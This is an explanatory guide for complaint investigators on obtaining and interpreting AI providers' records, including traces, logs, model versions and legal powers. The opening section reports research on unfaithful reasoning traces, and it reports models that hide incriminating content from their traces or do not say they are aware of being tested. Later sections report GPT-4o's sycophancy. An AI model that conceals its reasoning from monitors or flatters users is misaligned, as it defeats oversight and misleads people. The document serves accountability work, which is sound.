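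So an investigator who reads only the answer would miss a great deal, but the trace would still leave some influences hidden. The exact percentages are less certain, because Young searched for keywords, which can miss a paraphrase or match an unrelated use of the word, and because a model may sometimes have chosen the wrong answer without the hint's help. The share of cases with hint-related words only in the trace also varied by model, from 19.6 to 94.7 per cent. In its review of earlier research, *Lie to Me* (2026) adds that faithfulness, meaning how well a trace reflects what drove the answer, depends on the task as well as the model. A provider's general assurance that its traces are reliable is therefore weak evidence about the trace for a single medical question.

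It is also hard to tell which lines in a trace mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, restarted models from successive points in their traces and counted how often they reached the same final answer. In one geometry problem, two lines looked like equally routine checks for a mistake, but the first made no difference and the second raised the chance of the model reaching its final answer from about 52 to 94 per cent. AI judges that read the traces could only partly identify the important steps. The study mostly tested small models on maths problems, but the result is a good reason not to base a finding on one quoted sentence.

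Some of a trace may be written after the model has already settled on its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) examined nine open-weight models and found that they often reached an answer internally before the trace did, then kept producing plausible reasoning.

Traces may deserve more weight. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) found that traces from several leading models were easy to follow and contained the reasoning a person would need to reach the same answer. Such traces are useful to an investigator, but they do not prove that the model reached its answer that way. The result may not hold for newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra has more control over its trace than its predecessor and is less likely to include incriminating information. Anthropic says its Mythos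 5 model does not always put its awareness of being tested into words.

The investigator may not get the original trace. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for software developers, explains that customers receive either a summary written by a different model or, by default on many models, no readable text. They receive the full trace only in encrypted form. A deployer such as the letting agency could not supply a readable copy, so the investigator would have to ask Anthropic.

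Asking the chatbot to explain its answer later is no substitute for the provider's records. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) found that reasoning traces influence models' answers, but that the explanations models give when asked don't mention this influence.

*Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) advises researchers who use traces as evidence to check whether the traces represent what the model relied on. An investigator can similarly treat each line of a trace as a lead to check. If the trace mentions warfarin, the word was probably in the model's input, and the investigator can confirm this in the log. The word may have been in the input even if the trace doesn't mention it. To find out whether the man's request for short answers made the difference, the investigator can ask for a replay without that request.

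### What the company had changed and tested

Companies often test changes on some of their users first. Experiment settings show which version the complainant received, and could explain why two people with the same app were treated differently. A label such as "concise, group B" is useful only if the company also explains what group B received. Users can move between groups, so the records must show the complainant's setting on the day of the disputed reply.

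A change log lists updates to the model, system prompt, filters and other software. It shows what was new on that day, but a recent change may not have caused the harm. According to the *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI removed suicide and self-harm from its list of disallowed content on 12 February 2025. The Raines say that their son's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 by April. The timing fits their argument, but a teenager in growing distress might have used ChatGPT more anyway. The published change was also to the Model Spec, which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, so only internal records could show when, or whether, OpenAI changed the model their son was using.

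Pre-release test results can show whether a company knew about a weakness before launch, but a lot depends on how it tested. The Raines' lawyers cite an OpenAI document from August 2025 in which GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on a self-harm test made up of single questions, but 73.5 per cent when the test used longer conversations. A company that had run only the first test might honestly have believed the model was safe, but it would have had no good reason to assume the same about long conversations.

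Published results need checking as well. OpenAI ran many of GPT-6 Astra's safety tests on deliberately difficult cases and without the filters that protect its products, so the failure rates do not measure how often ordinary users encounter problems. The scores for older models may come from later versions of those models than the ones first released. On 22 September 2026, 19 days after publishing the results, OpenAI corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of health answers, because it had set up the earlier tests wrongly. Even accurate scores would be weak evidence of whether one reply to a man on warfarin was safe.

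### Two request lists

Asking a provider for all its records would overwhelm a complaint body. De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied a Dutch city's public register of algorithms in *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*. They consider total access unfeasible, partly because the data is sensitive and partly because source code does not explain a decision without the data. They also describe proposals to direct information at intermediaries, such as oversight bodies, that have the skills to use it. An ombudsman can ask for more detail than a public register contains, but should be able to explain why it needs each record.

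The following lists adapt the recommendations of Ezell and colleagues to individual complaints. In every case, the investigator would ask the provider for:

1. The disputed conversation, with times, identifiers, edited messages and alternative replies.
2. The model version behind each disputed reply, and any switch to another model.
3. The system prompt in force, including whatever the software inserted into it.
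4. Any memory, custom instructions, files or web pages that the software added to the model's input.
5. Any message that a safety filter flagged, blocked or altered, and what happened next.
6. Known faults, and changes to the product, in the week before and the week after.
7. A list of missing records, with the reason for each and the date of any deletion.

If the complaint involves a death, serious injury, a large financial loss or a likely systemic issue, the investigator would also ask for:

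1. Filter scores for the relevant period, with the thresholds for action.
2. The original reasoning trace, or confirmation that only a summary exists.
3. Human review notes and any action that followed.
4. The user's experiment groups and a description of what each group received.
5. The temperature and other settings needed for replay.
6. Internal change logs for the model, system prompt, filters and memory.
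7. Pre-release tests for this kind of harm, including the methods and known failures.
8. Similar complaints and internal incident reports.
9. Supervised access to the same model version.

A complaint about an agent also needs a record of what its tools did, even if the loss is small.

### Applying the lists to the ibuprofen complaint

Suppose the provider sends the minimum set. The man asked about ibuprofen for a sore knee on 9 June and did not mention warfarin in that chat, but the text assembled for the model included a memory entry from March that read "Takes warfarin." The chatbot replied that a few days of ibuprofen would do no harm. With a short opinion from a pharmacist, the investigator could find that the chatbot gave unsafe advice even though the relevant fact was in its input. She would not need to find out why the model failed to use it.

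If the entry existed but the software had not added it to the text, the case would be harder, because the pharmacist would have to judge whether a safe answer to *any* adult should have mentioned blood thinners or asked about other medicines. The investigator might also check what the company had told users about its memory feature, since the man could reasonably have expected it to take account of his medication.

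Because he was seriously injured, the investigator also requests the second set of records. The filter scores are low, as she expected. The trace mentions his knee but not warfarin, which is inconclusive. The experiment settings are more useful. They show that on 2 June the company put him in a group whose system prompt discouraged "repetitive" warnings. The change log shows that the company ended the experiment on 16 June. The company's pre-release tests covered questions about common medicines, but only with memory turned off.

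She could have determined what the chatbot told him without the extra records, but they give her reason to suspect a systemic issue and a specific explanation to test. She can ask the provider to replay the conversation with each version of the system prompt and compare how often the chatbot leaves out the warning.

### When a record is missing

A missing record weakens only the findings that depend on it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend that investigators state their confidence in each finding. In their invented example, a financial firm's AI agent steers clients towards a fraudulent product. The model's provider can examine its training data and trace the cause with high confidence. The firm, which has logs but not the model, can do so with medium confidence. An outside regulator that sees only the agent's behaviour has low confidence about the cause. A complaint body usually starts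 in the regulator's position and moves closer to the firm's as it obtains logs.

This approach suits complaints, although Dehghantanha and Homayoun acknowledge that nobody has evaluated their procedure across a range of real investigations. An investigator may be nearly certain what a model's reply was but have little idea why the model produced it.

| Missing record | What the investigator may still establish | What remains uncertain |
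|---|---|---|
| Full conversation | The disputed reply, if the complainant has a reliable copy | Whether other messages change its meaning |
| Assembled text | What the user and chatbot wrote | Whether memory or a web page reached the model |
| System prompt | Whether the reply was wrong | Whether standing instructions contributed |
| Model version | What the chatbot told the person | Whether later tests use the same model |
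| Filter scores and review notes | Whether the chatbot showed a warning or stopped | What the company had noticed |
| Reasoning trace | What happened and whether the reply was wrong | A possible lead to the cause |
| Experiment settings and change logs | What happened to this complainant | Whether a particular change affected others |
| Pre-release tests | Whether this reply was unsafe | Whether the company knew of the weakness |

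The investigator should also note why any record is missing. The company may have deleted it on schedule, withheld it or never stored it. Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* confirms that zero data retention agreements also cover reasoning traces, so a missing trace under such an agreement would not suggest that the company was hiding something.

### Other people's data

Logs about one complainant often contain information about other people. The man may have asked about his wife's depression in the same chat. If the couple's agent could read their email, its logs may include messages from friends who know nothing about the complaint. An investigator who compares the letting agency's replies to different customers may receive those customers' names, phone numbers and incomes.

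The best protection is to request only the records the case requires. In the warfarin case, the investigator needs the conversation of 9 June and the memory entry, and she needs the March chat only if somebody disputes that entry. She would need much more in a case like the Raines', where the alleged harm built up over months and the company relies on the full history. She could still begin with dates and message counts, then request the text from the periods that matter.

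Redaction can protect people without making the record useless. Complaint staff can read the original in a secure system and quote only a short extract in the published decision. If the provider insists on redacting the log first, it should replace each name with a consistent label, such as "Person A", so that the investigator can tell people apart. It should also mark the position, length and reason for every deletion, and keep the original in case of a dispute. Automatic redaction needs particular care, because software that removes health information could delete a drug name, such as "warfarin", that the investigator needs.

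## Getting records and answers from the provider

An investigator may know which records she needs but have no power to make the company hand them over. She can ask for them, rely on the rules of a scheme the company belongs to, serve a legal notice, go through another authority, or seek a court order. The stronger methods tend to take longer, so it usually makes sense to start with a polite request that mentions the stronger methods she could use next.

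| Method | Who can use it | How long it takes | If the company refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary request | Any complaint body, with the complainant's consent | As long as the company likes | The body tries something stronger or decides without the record |
| Duty under a scheme's rules | A scheme the company belongs to | Usually weeks | The scheme can decide the case on the other evidence |
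| Statutory notice | Data protection and consumer regulators, US state attorneys general, some ombudsmen and rights commissions | The notice sets a deadline, but a court challenge can add months | Fines, or a court order to comply |
| Request through another authority | In the EU, public bodies that enforce fundamental rights | No fixed limit | The other authority can use its own powers |
| Court order | Someone bringing a claim, or a body whose founding law allows it | Often months | Penalties for contempt of court |

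### Asking first

A voluntary request takes little effort, and a company may cooperate just to close the complaint. The investigator should enclose the complainant's signed consent, since a provider has good reason not to send someone's chats to a stranger.

She should ask questions as well as requesting records. If she asks whether the chatbot gives safe advice about ibuprofen, the provider will probably reply with a paragraph about its commitment to safety. In the warfarin case, she would do better to ask:

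- Was the memory entry "Takes warfarin" in the text the model processed at 20:14 UTC on 9 June?
- Which systems did you search to find out, and who searched them?
- Had anyone reported missing warnings about medicines before that date?
- Which of your answers come from a record, and which are you inferring?

The investigator asks the second question because a company that says it has no record may have looked in the wrong place. The investigator should also ask for a named employee who can answer follow-up questions, because a complaints handler may in good faith pass on an engineer's guess as fact.

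If the company ignores the request, it breaks no law. The investigator then needs a stronger method, or enough other evidence to decide the case.

### When a scheme's rules require an answer

A company that joins a complaints scheme must normally answer the scheme's questions, as banks must answer the Financial Ombudsman Service. No such scheme covers consumer chatbots yet. The closest evidence on how large technology companies would behave in one comes from the Digital Services Act's dispute bodies for social media users. Platforms must deal with these bodies in good faith but don't have to follow their decisions.

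Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) covers the year to March 2026. After accepting a dispute, the centre asks the platform for the content in question. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the centre may decide for the user by default. Of the nearly 10,300 decisions it made that year, 7,378 (72 per cent) were default decisions. Decisions took 65 days on average.

The platforms' failure to send content mattered most where the evidence was private. When somebody complained that a platform had left up a harmful post, the centre could often follow a link and read it, and only about a third of those decisions were defaults, compared with about two-thirds for posts the platform had removed. The centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts, but saw the content and made a decision based on it in fewer than 150. Some platforms said they couldn't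 find the content, even though the user had supplied the details that the centre and the platforms had agreed were enough to identify it. Others sent the text of the user's profile, which was of little use.

A chatbot conversation is private too, though a complainant who has exported it is better placed than somebody locked out of an account.

Default decisions can also be wrong. In the few suspension cases where the centre saw the content, it sided with the user only 35 per cent of the time. If the other cases were similar, about two-thirds of the users who won by default would have lost on the evidence. The true share could be lower, because platforms may have been more willing to send content when they expected to win. The decisions also aren't binding, so a user who wins by default may remain locked out. The centre says it hears from frustrated users every week.

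*State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues, describes a similar problem at User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin. In cases about restricted content that User Rights expected the platform to supply, 66 per cent of its decisions rested on missing information, and nearly all of those favoured the complainant. TikTok's final treatment of the content matched User Rights' recommendation in almost 90 per cent of cases, but Meta's did so in only about 13 per cent. Two of the article's writers work for User Rights and the others for a company that sells moderation software and advice to platforms, so they have an interest in presenting the system as worth investing in, though the Meta figure does little to support that view.

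Some of the evidence was missing because of registration and technical problems rather than refusal. Austria's dispute body reported that a platform's complicated registration process hindered cooperation in about 44 per cent of admissible cases. Hungary's had technical problems all year with the portal it used to exchange cases with a platform. A complaint body that expects AI cases should therefore agree a secure channel and a contact with each of the main providers before it needs them. Early contact can also settle cases. User Rights begins by sending the platform the complainant's explanation, and in 35.8 per cent of its completed cases the platform reversed its own decision at that stage.

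### Statutory notices

A statutory notice orders a company to supply particular information by a deadline. Britain's data protection regulator, for example, can serve an information notice on a company that handles personal data. The company normally has at least 28 days, the time allowed for an appeal, but in urgent cases the regulator can demand an answer after 24 hours. If the company doesn't comply, the regulator can fine it or ask a court to order compliance. An ombudsman may not see the answers, because the regulator collects them for its own investigation.

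The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the regulation that amended the AI Act in July, gives the AI Office two ways to ask a company for information. The company may ignore a *simple request*, but if it replies, the AI Office can fine it for an incorrect or misleading answer. A *decision* obliges the company to reply. If it doesn't, the AI Office can fine it and add daily penalties of up to 5 per cent of its average daily income or turnover. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion a year, the daily penalty could be about €1.4 million. Officials can also inspect business premises in the EU, copy records and question staff.

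The simple request would be a good model for an AI ombudsman. A provider with nothing to hide could answer quickly and informally, but it would still have a strong reason to check its facts.

American state attorneys general have made the broadest demands so far. On 12 June 2026, several of them served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for documents. The company promised to respond "constructively" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*). The subpoena's subjects included advertising, user engagement, health data, children and older users, and the model's sycophancy, according to the *Wall Street Journal* (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General*). Documents on these subjects could show how the company designed and monitored ChatGPT, but an individual complainant would still need the record of their own conversation.

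Four months later, eight states sued OpenAI. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that they filed separately in their own courts and accused the company of misleading consumers about safety. Among other things, they allege that ChatGPT can give dangerous medical advice. OpenAI responded that it had introduced parental controls, break reminders and other protections for young users. The lawsuits don't prove that the subpoena worked, because the states could have built their cases on public reports and earlier lawsuits, including one that Florida filed at the start of June.

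The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT, and some also want limits on the development of self-improving models. If the man on warfarin lived in Iowa, his experience might help the state's lawyers, but they would not represent him and would have no particular reason to get him his chat log.

A notice can also lead to a long dispute over whether the company must obey it. After a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, the province's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI for information and then ordered it to produce documents. The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026) reported on 30 October that the company had asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order. OpenAI is entitled to do this, and a court may agree that the order goes too far. By then, however, more than eight months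 had passed since the shooting, longer than many retention periods.

Canada's federal privacy commissioner reached a result faster in a case about sexualised deepfakes made with Grok. The investigation began in January and the commissioner announced the finding in June (Karadeglija, 2026, *Privacy commissioner says Grok deepfakes violated Canadian privacy law*). Users had shared the images on X, so some of the evidence was already public. The commissioner would have depended much more on the company if the complaint had concerned a private conversation.

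### Going through another authority: Article 77

Article 77 of the EU AI Act also gives public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies and data protection authorities, access to documents that the Act requires. The 2026 amendments changed whom these bodies ask and which systems they can ask about. The *Article 77* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu shows the old and new wording together.

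| | Original text | Amended text |
|---|---|---|
| Whom the rights body asks | Not specified | The market surveillance authority |
| Which systems | High-risk systems listed in Annex III | No such limit |
| What it can obtain | Documentation created or maintained under the Act | Information or documentation created or maintained under the Act |
| Format | Accessible language and format | Accessible language and a machine-readable electronic format |
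| What the market surveillance authority does | Receives notice of the request | Grants access, and asks the provider or deployer for the material if necessary |
| Technical testing | High-risk systems only | High-risk systems only |

The European Commission's *Article 77* page has shown the original text with a warning that it is out of date. An investigator who copied that wording could easily send her request to the wrong place.

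Suppose the woman with the Nigerian surname was looking for a flat in Dublin, and the Irish Human Rights and Equality Commission (IHREC) took up her case. IHREC would ask the Irish market surveillance authority for the documents it needed. If the authority didn't have them, it would have to ask the letting agency or the chatbot's provider "without undue delay". If the system was high-risk and the documents didn't show whether discrimination had occurred, IHREC could make a reasoned request for technical testing. The authority would then have to organise the tests within a reasonable time and involve IHREC closely.

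IHREC would probably get very little this way. Annex III covers systems that, for example, screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness, but not a chatbot that answers questions about available flats, so IHREC could not ask for testing. The amended Article 77 is no longer limited to high-risk systems, so IHREC could still request documents, but only those created or maintained under the Act. The Act requires little paperwork for most AI systems, and the agency keeps its chat logs and property list for business reasons rather than to comply with it.

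The AI Office acts as a market surveillance authority for a model developer's own chatbot, so a rights body investigating a complaint about one would presumably have to send its request there. Article 77 doesn't set out a procedure for this.

IHREC foresaw some of these problems in its *Observations on the draft revised Interpretative Note* (2025), a letter to the Irish government that criticised both the draft guidance on the original article and the proposal to amend it. IHREC said the guidance risked narrowing the article by implying that rights bodies had to give detailed reasons for wanting documents. It pointed out that the original text requires a reasoned request only for testing. It argued that if a rights body has given reasons, authorities should not refuse documents because they find those reasons inadequate.

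IHREC also objected that the guidance omitted the right to documents in accessible language. Its lawyers would need an explanation they could follow, and sometimes the raw data too. IHREC argued that documents they couldn't understand should automatically count as insufficient, which would allow it to ask for testing. It wanted "close involvement" in the tests to mean taking part at every stage. This is sensible, because a test designed without knowledge of discrimination law could easily measure the wrong thing.

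Its main objection to the amendment was that the market surveillance authority would become a gatekeeper that could delay or refuse access, or filter the information. The EU kept the authority in that role but said that it "shall grant" access, subject to the article's conditions. The EU also stated in the regulation's preamble that rights bodies keep any power they have under other laws to question companies directly. That largely addresses the concern about losing direct access, at least in countries where rights bodies have such powers. The concern about delay still seems justified, because the final text sets no deadline.

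An intermediary may already have the documents, and its staff may understand them better. It could also help prevent duplicate requests. Ireland has nine designated rights bodies, and one of them, IHREC, warned that their requests could overlap.

### The logs the AI Act requires

The AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems would make investigations much easier. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically. Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months in most cases, and Article 26 places a similar duty on deployers. Under Article 21, a provider must give access to the logs to any competent authority that makes a reasoned request.

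Six months would have been long enough for the man on warfarin, who complained 45 days after his chat. But an ordinary chatbot usually isn't high-risk, even when somebody asks it a medical question. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that most agents count as AI systems under the Act but are not necessarily high-risk, so most of the Act's duties may not apply to them. It also argues that agents widen the gaps between what model developers, product makers and deployers know. Someone investigating the Lisbon booking might find that each company had only part of the record and that none had a duty under the Act to keep it.

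Even for high-risk systems, these duties have not started, because the EU postponed them to December 2027 or August 2028. Systems launched before the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. According to the amending regulation's preamble, the exemption also covers new copies of the same type and model. A recruitment tool launched in 2026 could therefore remain exempt from the logging rules for years, even if new employers kept buying it.

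That may happen less often than it sounds, because companies update AI products constantly, and replacing the underlying model might well count as a significant change. An investigator handling a complaint in 2028 should ask when the product went on sale and what has changed since, before accepting that the provider had no duty to keep logs.

### Court orders

A court can order a company to disclose relevant records, and a company that defies the order risks penalties for contempt. An ombudsman can apply for such an order only if its founding law allows it. A claimant can seek disclosure as part of the case, and in England and Wales can sometimes do so before the claim begins. Seeking disclosure may be worthwhile for a serious injury, but the couple could spend far more than £540 applying for the agent's logs.

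The Tumbler Ridge case gives an idea of which provider records litigation can make public. Victims' families and the British Columbia government have filed dozens of negligence claims against OpenAI in California. OpenAI confirmed that it had banned an account linked to the attacker in June 2025 for violent content, but a second account stayed active. It asked the court to seal the attacker's ChatGPT conversations, citing the police investigation and the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts when service providers may disclose users' communications. *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private* (Lee, 2026) reports that a federal judge refused to keep the conversations secret and that the court was due to release them on 8 December with only narrow redactions.

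The lawsuits had therefore brought the conversations before a judge, while the privacy commissioner's order had led to a court challenge. The comparison is rough, because the commissioner may have wanted different records, and lawyers are much more likely to take a case about a mass shooting than one about a refund.

### The companies' objections

A provider may object that a record contains trade secrets, that releasing it would invade other users' privacy or help attackers, or that the complaint body has no power in the provider's country. The investigator should ask which objections apply to each record, because one that justifies withholding a particular record often doesn't apply to others.

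A provider can hardly cite trade secrets to withhold the complainant's own messages and the model's replies. The objection is more reasonable for internal test methods or a detailed system prompt. Confidentiality rules partly address this concern. Article 78 of the AI Act, for instance, requires authorities to protect trade secrets and source code, and Article 77 applies those rules to the documents that rights bodies obtain. Other complaint bodies can promise similar protection in a written agreement, as long as the laws that govern them allow them to keep that promise.

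If that isn't enough, the company can allow a supervised inspection. The investigator, or an independent expert she appoints, reads the record on the company's premises or on a shared screen and takes notes without keeping a copy. She should watch an engineer search for the conversation identifier instead of accepting a page prepared in advance. The company should keep a sealed copy of what she saw, in case of an appeal.

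Confidential evidence can be unfair to the complainant, who cannot challenge what he hasn't seen. If the investigator intends to rely on a secret system prompt, she should at least tell him what it contained about medical warnings. She should be especially reluctant to reject his complaint because of evidence she cannot summarise for him.

Privacy is a serious objection when the records are about other people, but the complainant can consent to the release of his own chats. The Stored Communications Act lets providers disclose communications with a user's consent, although consent doesn't oblige them to. A complaint body may also have to improve its own safeguards. In October 2025, the Black Belt News Network reported that Appeals Centre Europe had received no content from YouTube and had decided only 29 of 343 eligible disputes. YouTube said the centre lacked the privacy safeguards needed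 for sharing user data. The two later signed a data-sharing agreement and YouTube began to send content, so the objection was negotiable. A complaint body should have its secure storage, access rules and deletion dates in writing before it contacts a provider.

Providers' security objections are often about specific details. If a provider reveals the exact score at which a self-harm filter blocks a reply, people may learn how to stay below it. But the investigator may only need to know whether the conversation reached that score and what the software did next. She could check this in a supervised inspection and leave the score out of the decision.

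The hardest objection to answer is that the provider is abroad. The AI Act applies to providers that sell into the EU wherever they are based, but the AI Office can inspect premises only within the EU. A complaint body should first look for a local subsidiary, which may be the company that contracts with users. It can also ask a regulator in the provider's home country for help. US law allows federal courts to order people and companies in their districts to produce evidence for a foreign tribunal, though it is uncertain whether an ombudsman would count as one.

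### Drawing conclusions from a refusal

A complaint body that cannot force a foreign company to produce a record may still be able to decide the case by drawing an *adverse inference*, which means concluding that a record the company withheld without good reason would probably have supported the other side. This only works if the body's decision binds the company, or at least embarrasses it. The social media platforms lost thousands of cases by default but could ignore the results.

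An adverse inference is narrower than a default decision. Under a default rule, the complainant wins the whole case because the company didn't take part. An investigator who draws an adverse inference still decides each point on the evidence, and counts the company's refusal to provide a record only towards the facts that record would have shown. This is slower, but less likely to let weak complaints succeed.

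Before drawing an inference from a missing record, the investigator should be satisfied that the company had it, or would have if it had obeyed a preservation request. She should have asked for the record specifically, warned the company what she might conclude without it, and considered any explanation the company gave. Her conclusion must also fit the other evidence.

Suppose the chatbot's provider admits that it has the text assembled for the model on 9 June, but calls it a trade secret and refuses even a supervised inspection. The man's export includes the memory entry "Takes warfarin", saved in March. The investigator could reasonably infer that the entry was in the text, because the provider could easily have shown her the text if it wasn't.

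If the provider deleted the assembled text on schedule before anyone complained, the investigator should not hold its absence against the provider. If the provider deleted the text a week after receiving a preservation request, she could justifiably infer that it was unfavourable to the provider, unless the provider had a convincing explanation. If the provider never stored the text, she has no basis for inferring what it contained, though she could criticise the provider for keeping poor records.

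Even a blatant refusal to hand over records supports only limited conclusions. The investigator could infer that the warfarin entry reached the model, but not that the company knew its chatbot was ignoring such entries, unless it had also withheld the records that would have shown what it knew. She also could not learn from the refusal why the model left out the warning.

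## Identifying the model version and re-running the conversation

Once an investigator has the provider's records, she can re-run the conversation to see how often the model gives the disputed reply. The result means little unless she tests the version that answered the complainant, and she can't identify that version from the product name on his screen.

### One name, several models

OpenAI launched GPT-6 in ChatGPT on 7 October 2026. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, three models share that name. Users on the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans get Sol, those on the Free and Go plans get Luna, and the Pro reasoning option uses Astra.

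Three weeks later OpenAI made GPT-6 more concise and less flattering, but only for some users. According to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which collects the company's announcements, the change went to Free users, Go users and people who had not signed in. Plus and Pro customers got it only in the model that ChatGPT can switch to once they reach their message limit, so a customer who reached the limit could have used two versions of GPT-6 in one afternoon without choosing either.

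The software can also switch models because of what the user writes. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, starting in October 2025 ChatGPT sent sensitive conversations, such as those showing acute distress, to GPT-5 Instant if the user had selected another non-reasoning model. In a complaint about self-harm, the most important reply may therefore have come from a model the user didn't select.

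Settings can change while the model stays the same. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the time GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on a question before answering. The company meant to change two of the thinking-time settings but accidentally also reduced a third, called Extended, which it restored on 4 February. For 25 days, customers who had asked for longer thinking got less of it, and an investigator could not have detected this from the model's name.

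A complainant who reopens the old chat and repeats the question may be testing a different model. When OpenAI removed GPT-5.1 from ChatGPT in March 2026, existing conversations continued automatically on newer models.

Companies also revise models without renaming them. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026 and revised it in August, but 9to5Mac reported that the revision applied only to regular ChatGPT conversations. In OpenAI's internal test of financial, medical and legal questions, the revised Sol gave replies with at least one factual error 68 per cent less often than GPT-5.5 Instant, an older ChatGPT model. If the man on warfarin got his answer from GPT-5.5 Instant in June, testing Sol in September would probably make ChatGPT look safer than it was when he used it.

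### GPT-4o in April 2025

The GPT-4o update that made the model flatter its users shows how quickly versions can change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives enough dates to work out which version ChatGPT served as "GPT-4o" on each day.

| Date in 2025 | What answered a user of GPT-4o |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | The old version, or the new one for a small test group |
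| 24 to 25 April | Either version, as the update spread |
| 26 April to late on 27 April | The new version |
| Late on 27 April to 28 April | The new version with a changed system prompt |
| 28 to 29 April | Either version, as OpenAI withdrew the update |
| After the withdrawal | The old version again |

OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged people into impulsive actions. Suppose a woman asked it on 26 April whether she should resign that night, and it told her to trust her instincts and send the email. If she complained and an investigator put the same question to GPT-4o on 2 May, it might well advise waiting until the next day, even though the model name would be the same.

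The public notes would not have helped much. OpenAI's entry for 25 April mentioned "subtle changes" that made the model more proactive and better at guiding conversations. The company later admitted that it had not proactively announced the update and that its notes lacked detail. It promised to do better, and it has been franker in some later entries, including the one about the thinking-time mistake. But GPT-4o had already received five major updates under the same name in less than a year.

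OpenAI's own checks had also missed the problem. Its automated tests and its trial with users had good results, but it had no test specifically for sycophancy. Some expert testers did feel the model's behaviour was slightly off. An investigator should therefore be cautious if a provider tells her that a version passed every test before launch.

Some versions last only a few days. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a release of another model, o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it, because its monitoring had detected an increase in flagged content.

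### Grok's changed instructions

Grok's fault in May 2025 came from its system prompt. In a statement quoted by VentureBeat, xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the prompt of Grok's response bot on X at about 3:15 a.m. on 14 May. An investigator who replayed one of the affected conversations with the right model but the normal system prompt would probably not have reproduced the fault.

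The statement gave the time of the change in "PST", but California was on daylight saving time in May, so the change could have happened at 10:15 or 11:15 UTC. If a complaint concerned a reply at 10:40 UTC, the altered prompt could have been responsible only if the change happened at 10:15. An investigator should ask for all times in UTC.

xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site where programmers share files and track changes to them. This gives outsiders a dated history of the instructions, which few providers offer. But the published prompt is only reliable if it matches the one in use. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever edited the prompt got round xAI's review process, and a person who can do that might also leave the public copy unchanged. It was the second such episode in three months.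 As The Decoder (2025) noted, xAI had blamed an unauthorised change for an incident in February too.

### How long a version stays available

Developers who build on a model can often select a dated release, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, which identifies the version much more precisely than "GPT-4o" does. These releases usually stay available to developers after the model is no longer in the consumer app. The dates below come from OpenAI's announcements.

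| Model | Dated release for developers | Left ChatGPT | Leaves the developer interface |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20 November 2024 | 13 February 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 26 August 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 13 February 2026 | 11 December 2026 |
| GPT-5.1 | 13 November 2025 | 11 March 2026 | 1 April 2027 |

GPT-5.1 was available in ChatGPT for only about four months. If a complainant has to give the provider eight weeks to respond and then takes a few months to recover or find help, the model may have been removed from the app before an investigator opens the case.

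OpenAI normally gives developers at least six months' notice before it withdraws a generally available model and three months for specialised variants, but it may give as little as two weeks for previews. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. Claude Opus 4.1, released on 5 August 2025 according to its dated name, stopped working on Anthropic's own platforms exactly a year later. Amazon and Google set separate retirement dates for the Claude models they host, so an investigator should check whether either still offers a version that Anthropic has withdrawn.

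A dated release may still differ from the version in the app. OpenAI used to offer developers chatgpt-4o-latest, an undated name for the newest GPT-4o in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Deprecations* records the name's removal on 17 February 2026. The GPT-4o releases still available to developers date from August and November 2024, so nobody outside OpenAI can use them to re-run a conversation from that weekend in April 2025.

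The companies could often bring a retired model back. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights (the numbers that make up a model) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. OpenAI lets some developers pay for dedicated capacity to run a model after its shutdown date. Ezell and colleagues recommend secure access that would give investigators the same model version and running conditions as in the incident. Investigators could get this access on site or through a special interface with technical support.

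To recreate the product, the provider needs the old system prompt, the filters and the code that inserted the user's memories, as well as the model's weights. An investigator who expects to need a replay should therefore include in her preservation request that the provider keep the whole configuration in working order.

### Why identical questions get different answers

A model's replies can vary even at a temperature of zero, when the software should always take the most likely token.

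Thinking Machines measured this by sending "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large open-weight model 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The model produced 80 different replies, and the most common appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed on Feynman's place of birth, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

The differences begin with rounding, which can make the result of a sum depend on the order of addition. If a computer adds 0.1 to a 1 followed by 20 zeros and then subtracts the large number, rounding removes the 0.1 and the answer is 0, but if it cancels the large numbers before adding 0.1, the answer is 0.1. A busy server processes several customers' requests together, and the number of requests in the batch can change the order in which it adds up the numbers for each one, so the results can vary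 with how many people are using the service. If two possible words are almost equally likely, this tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may change too.

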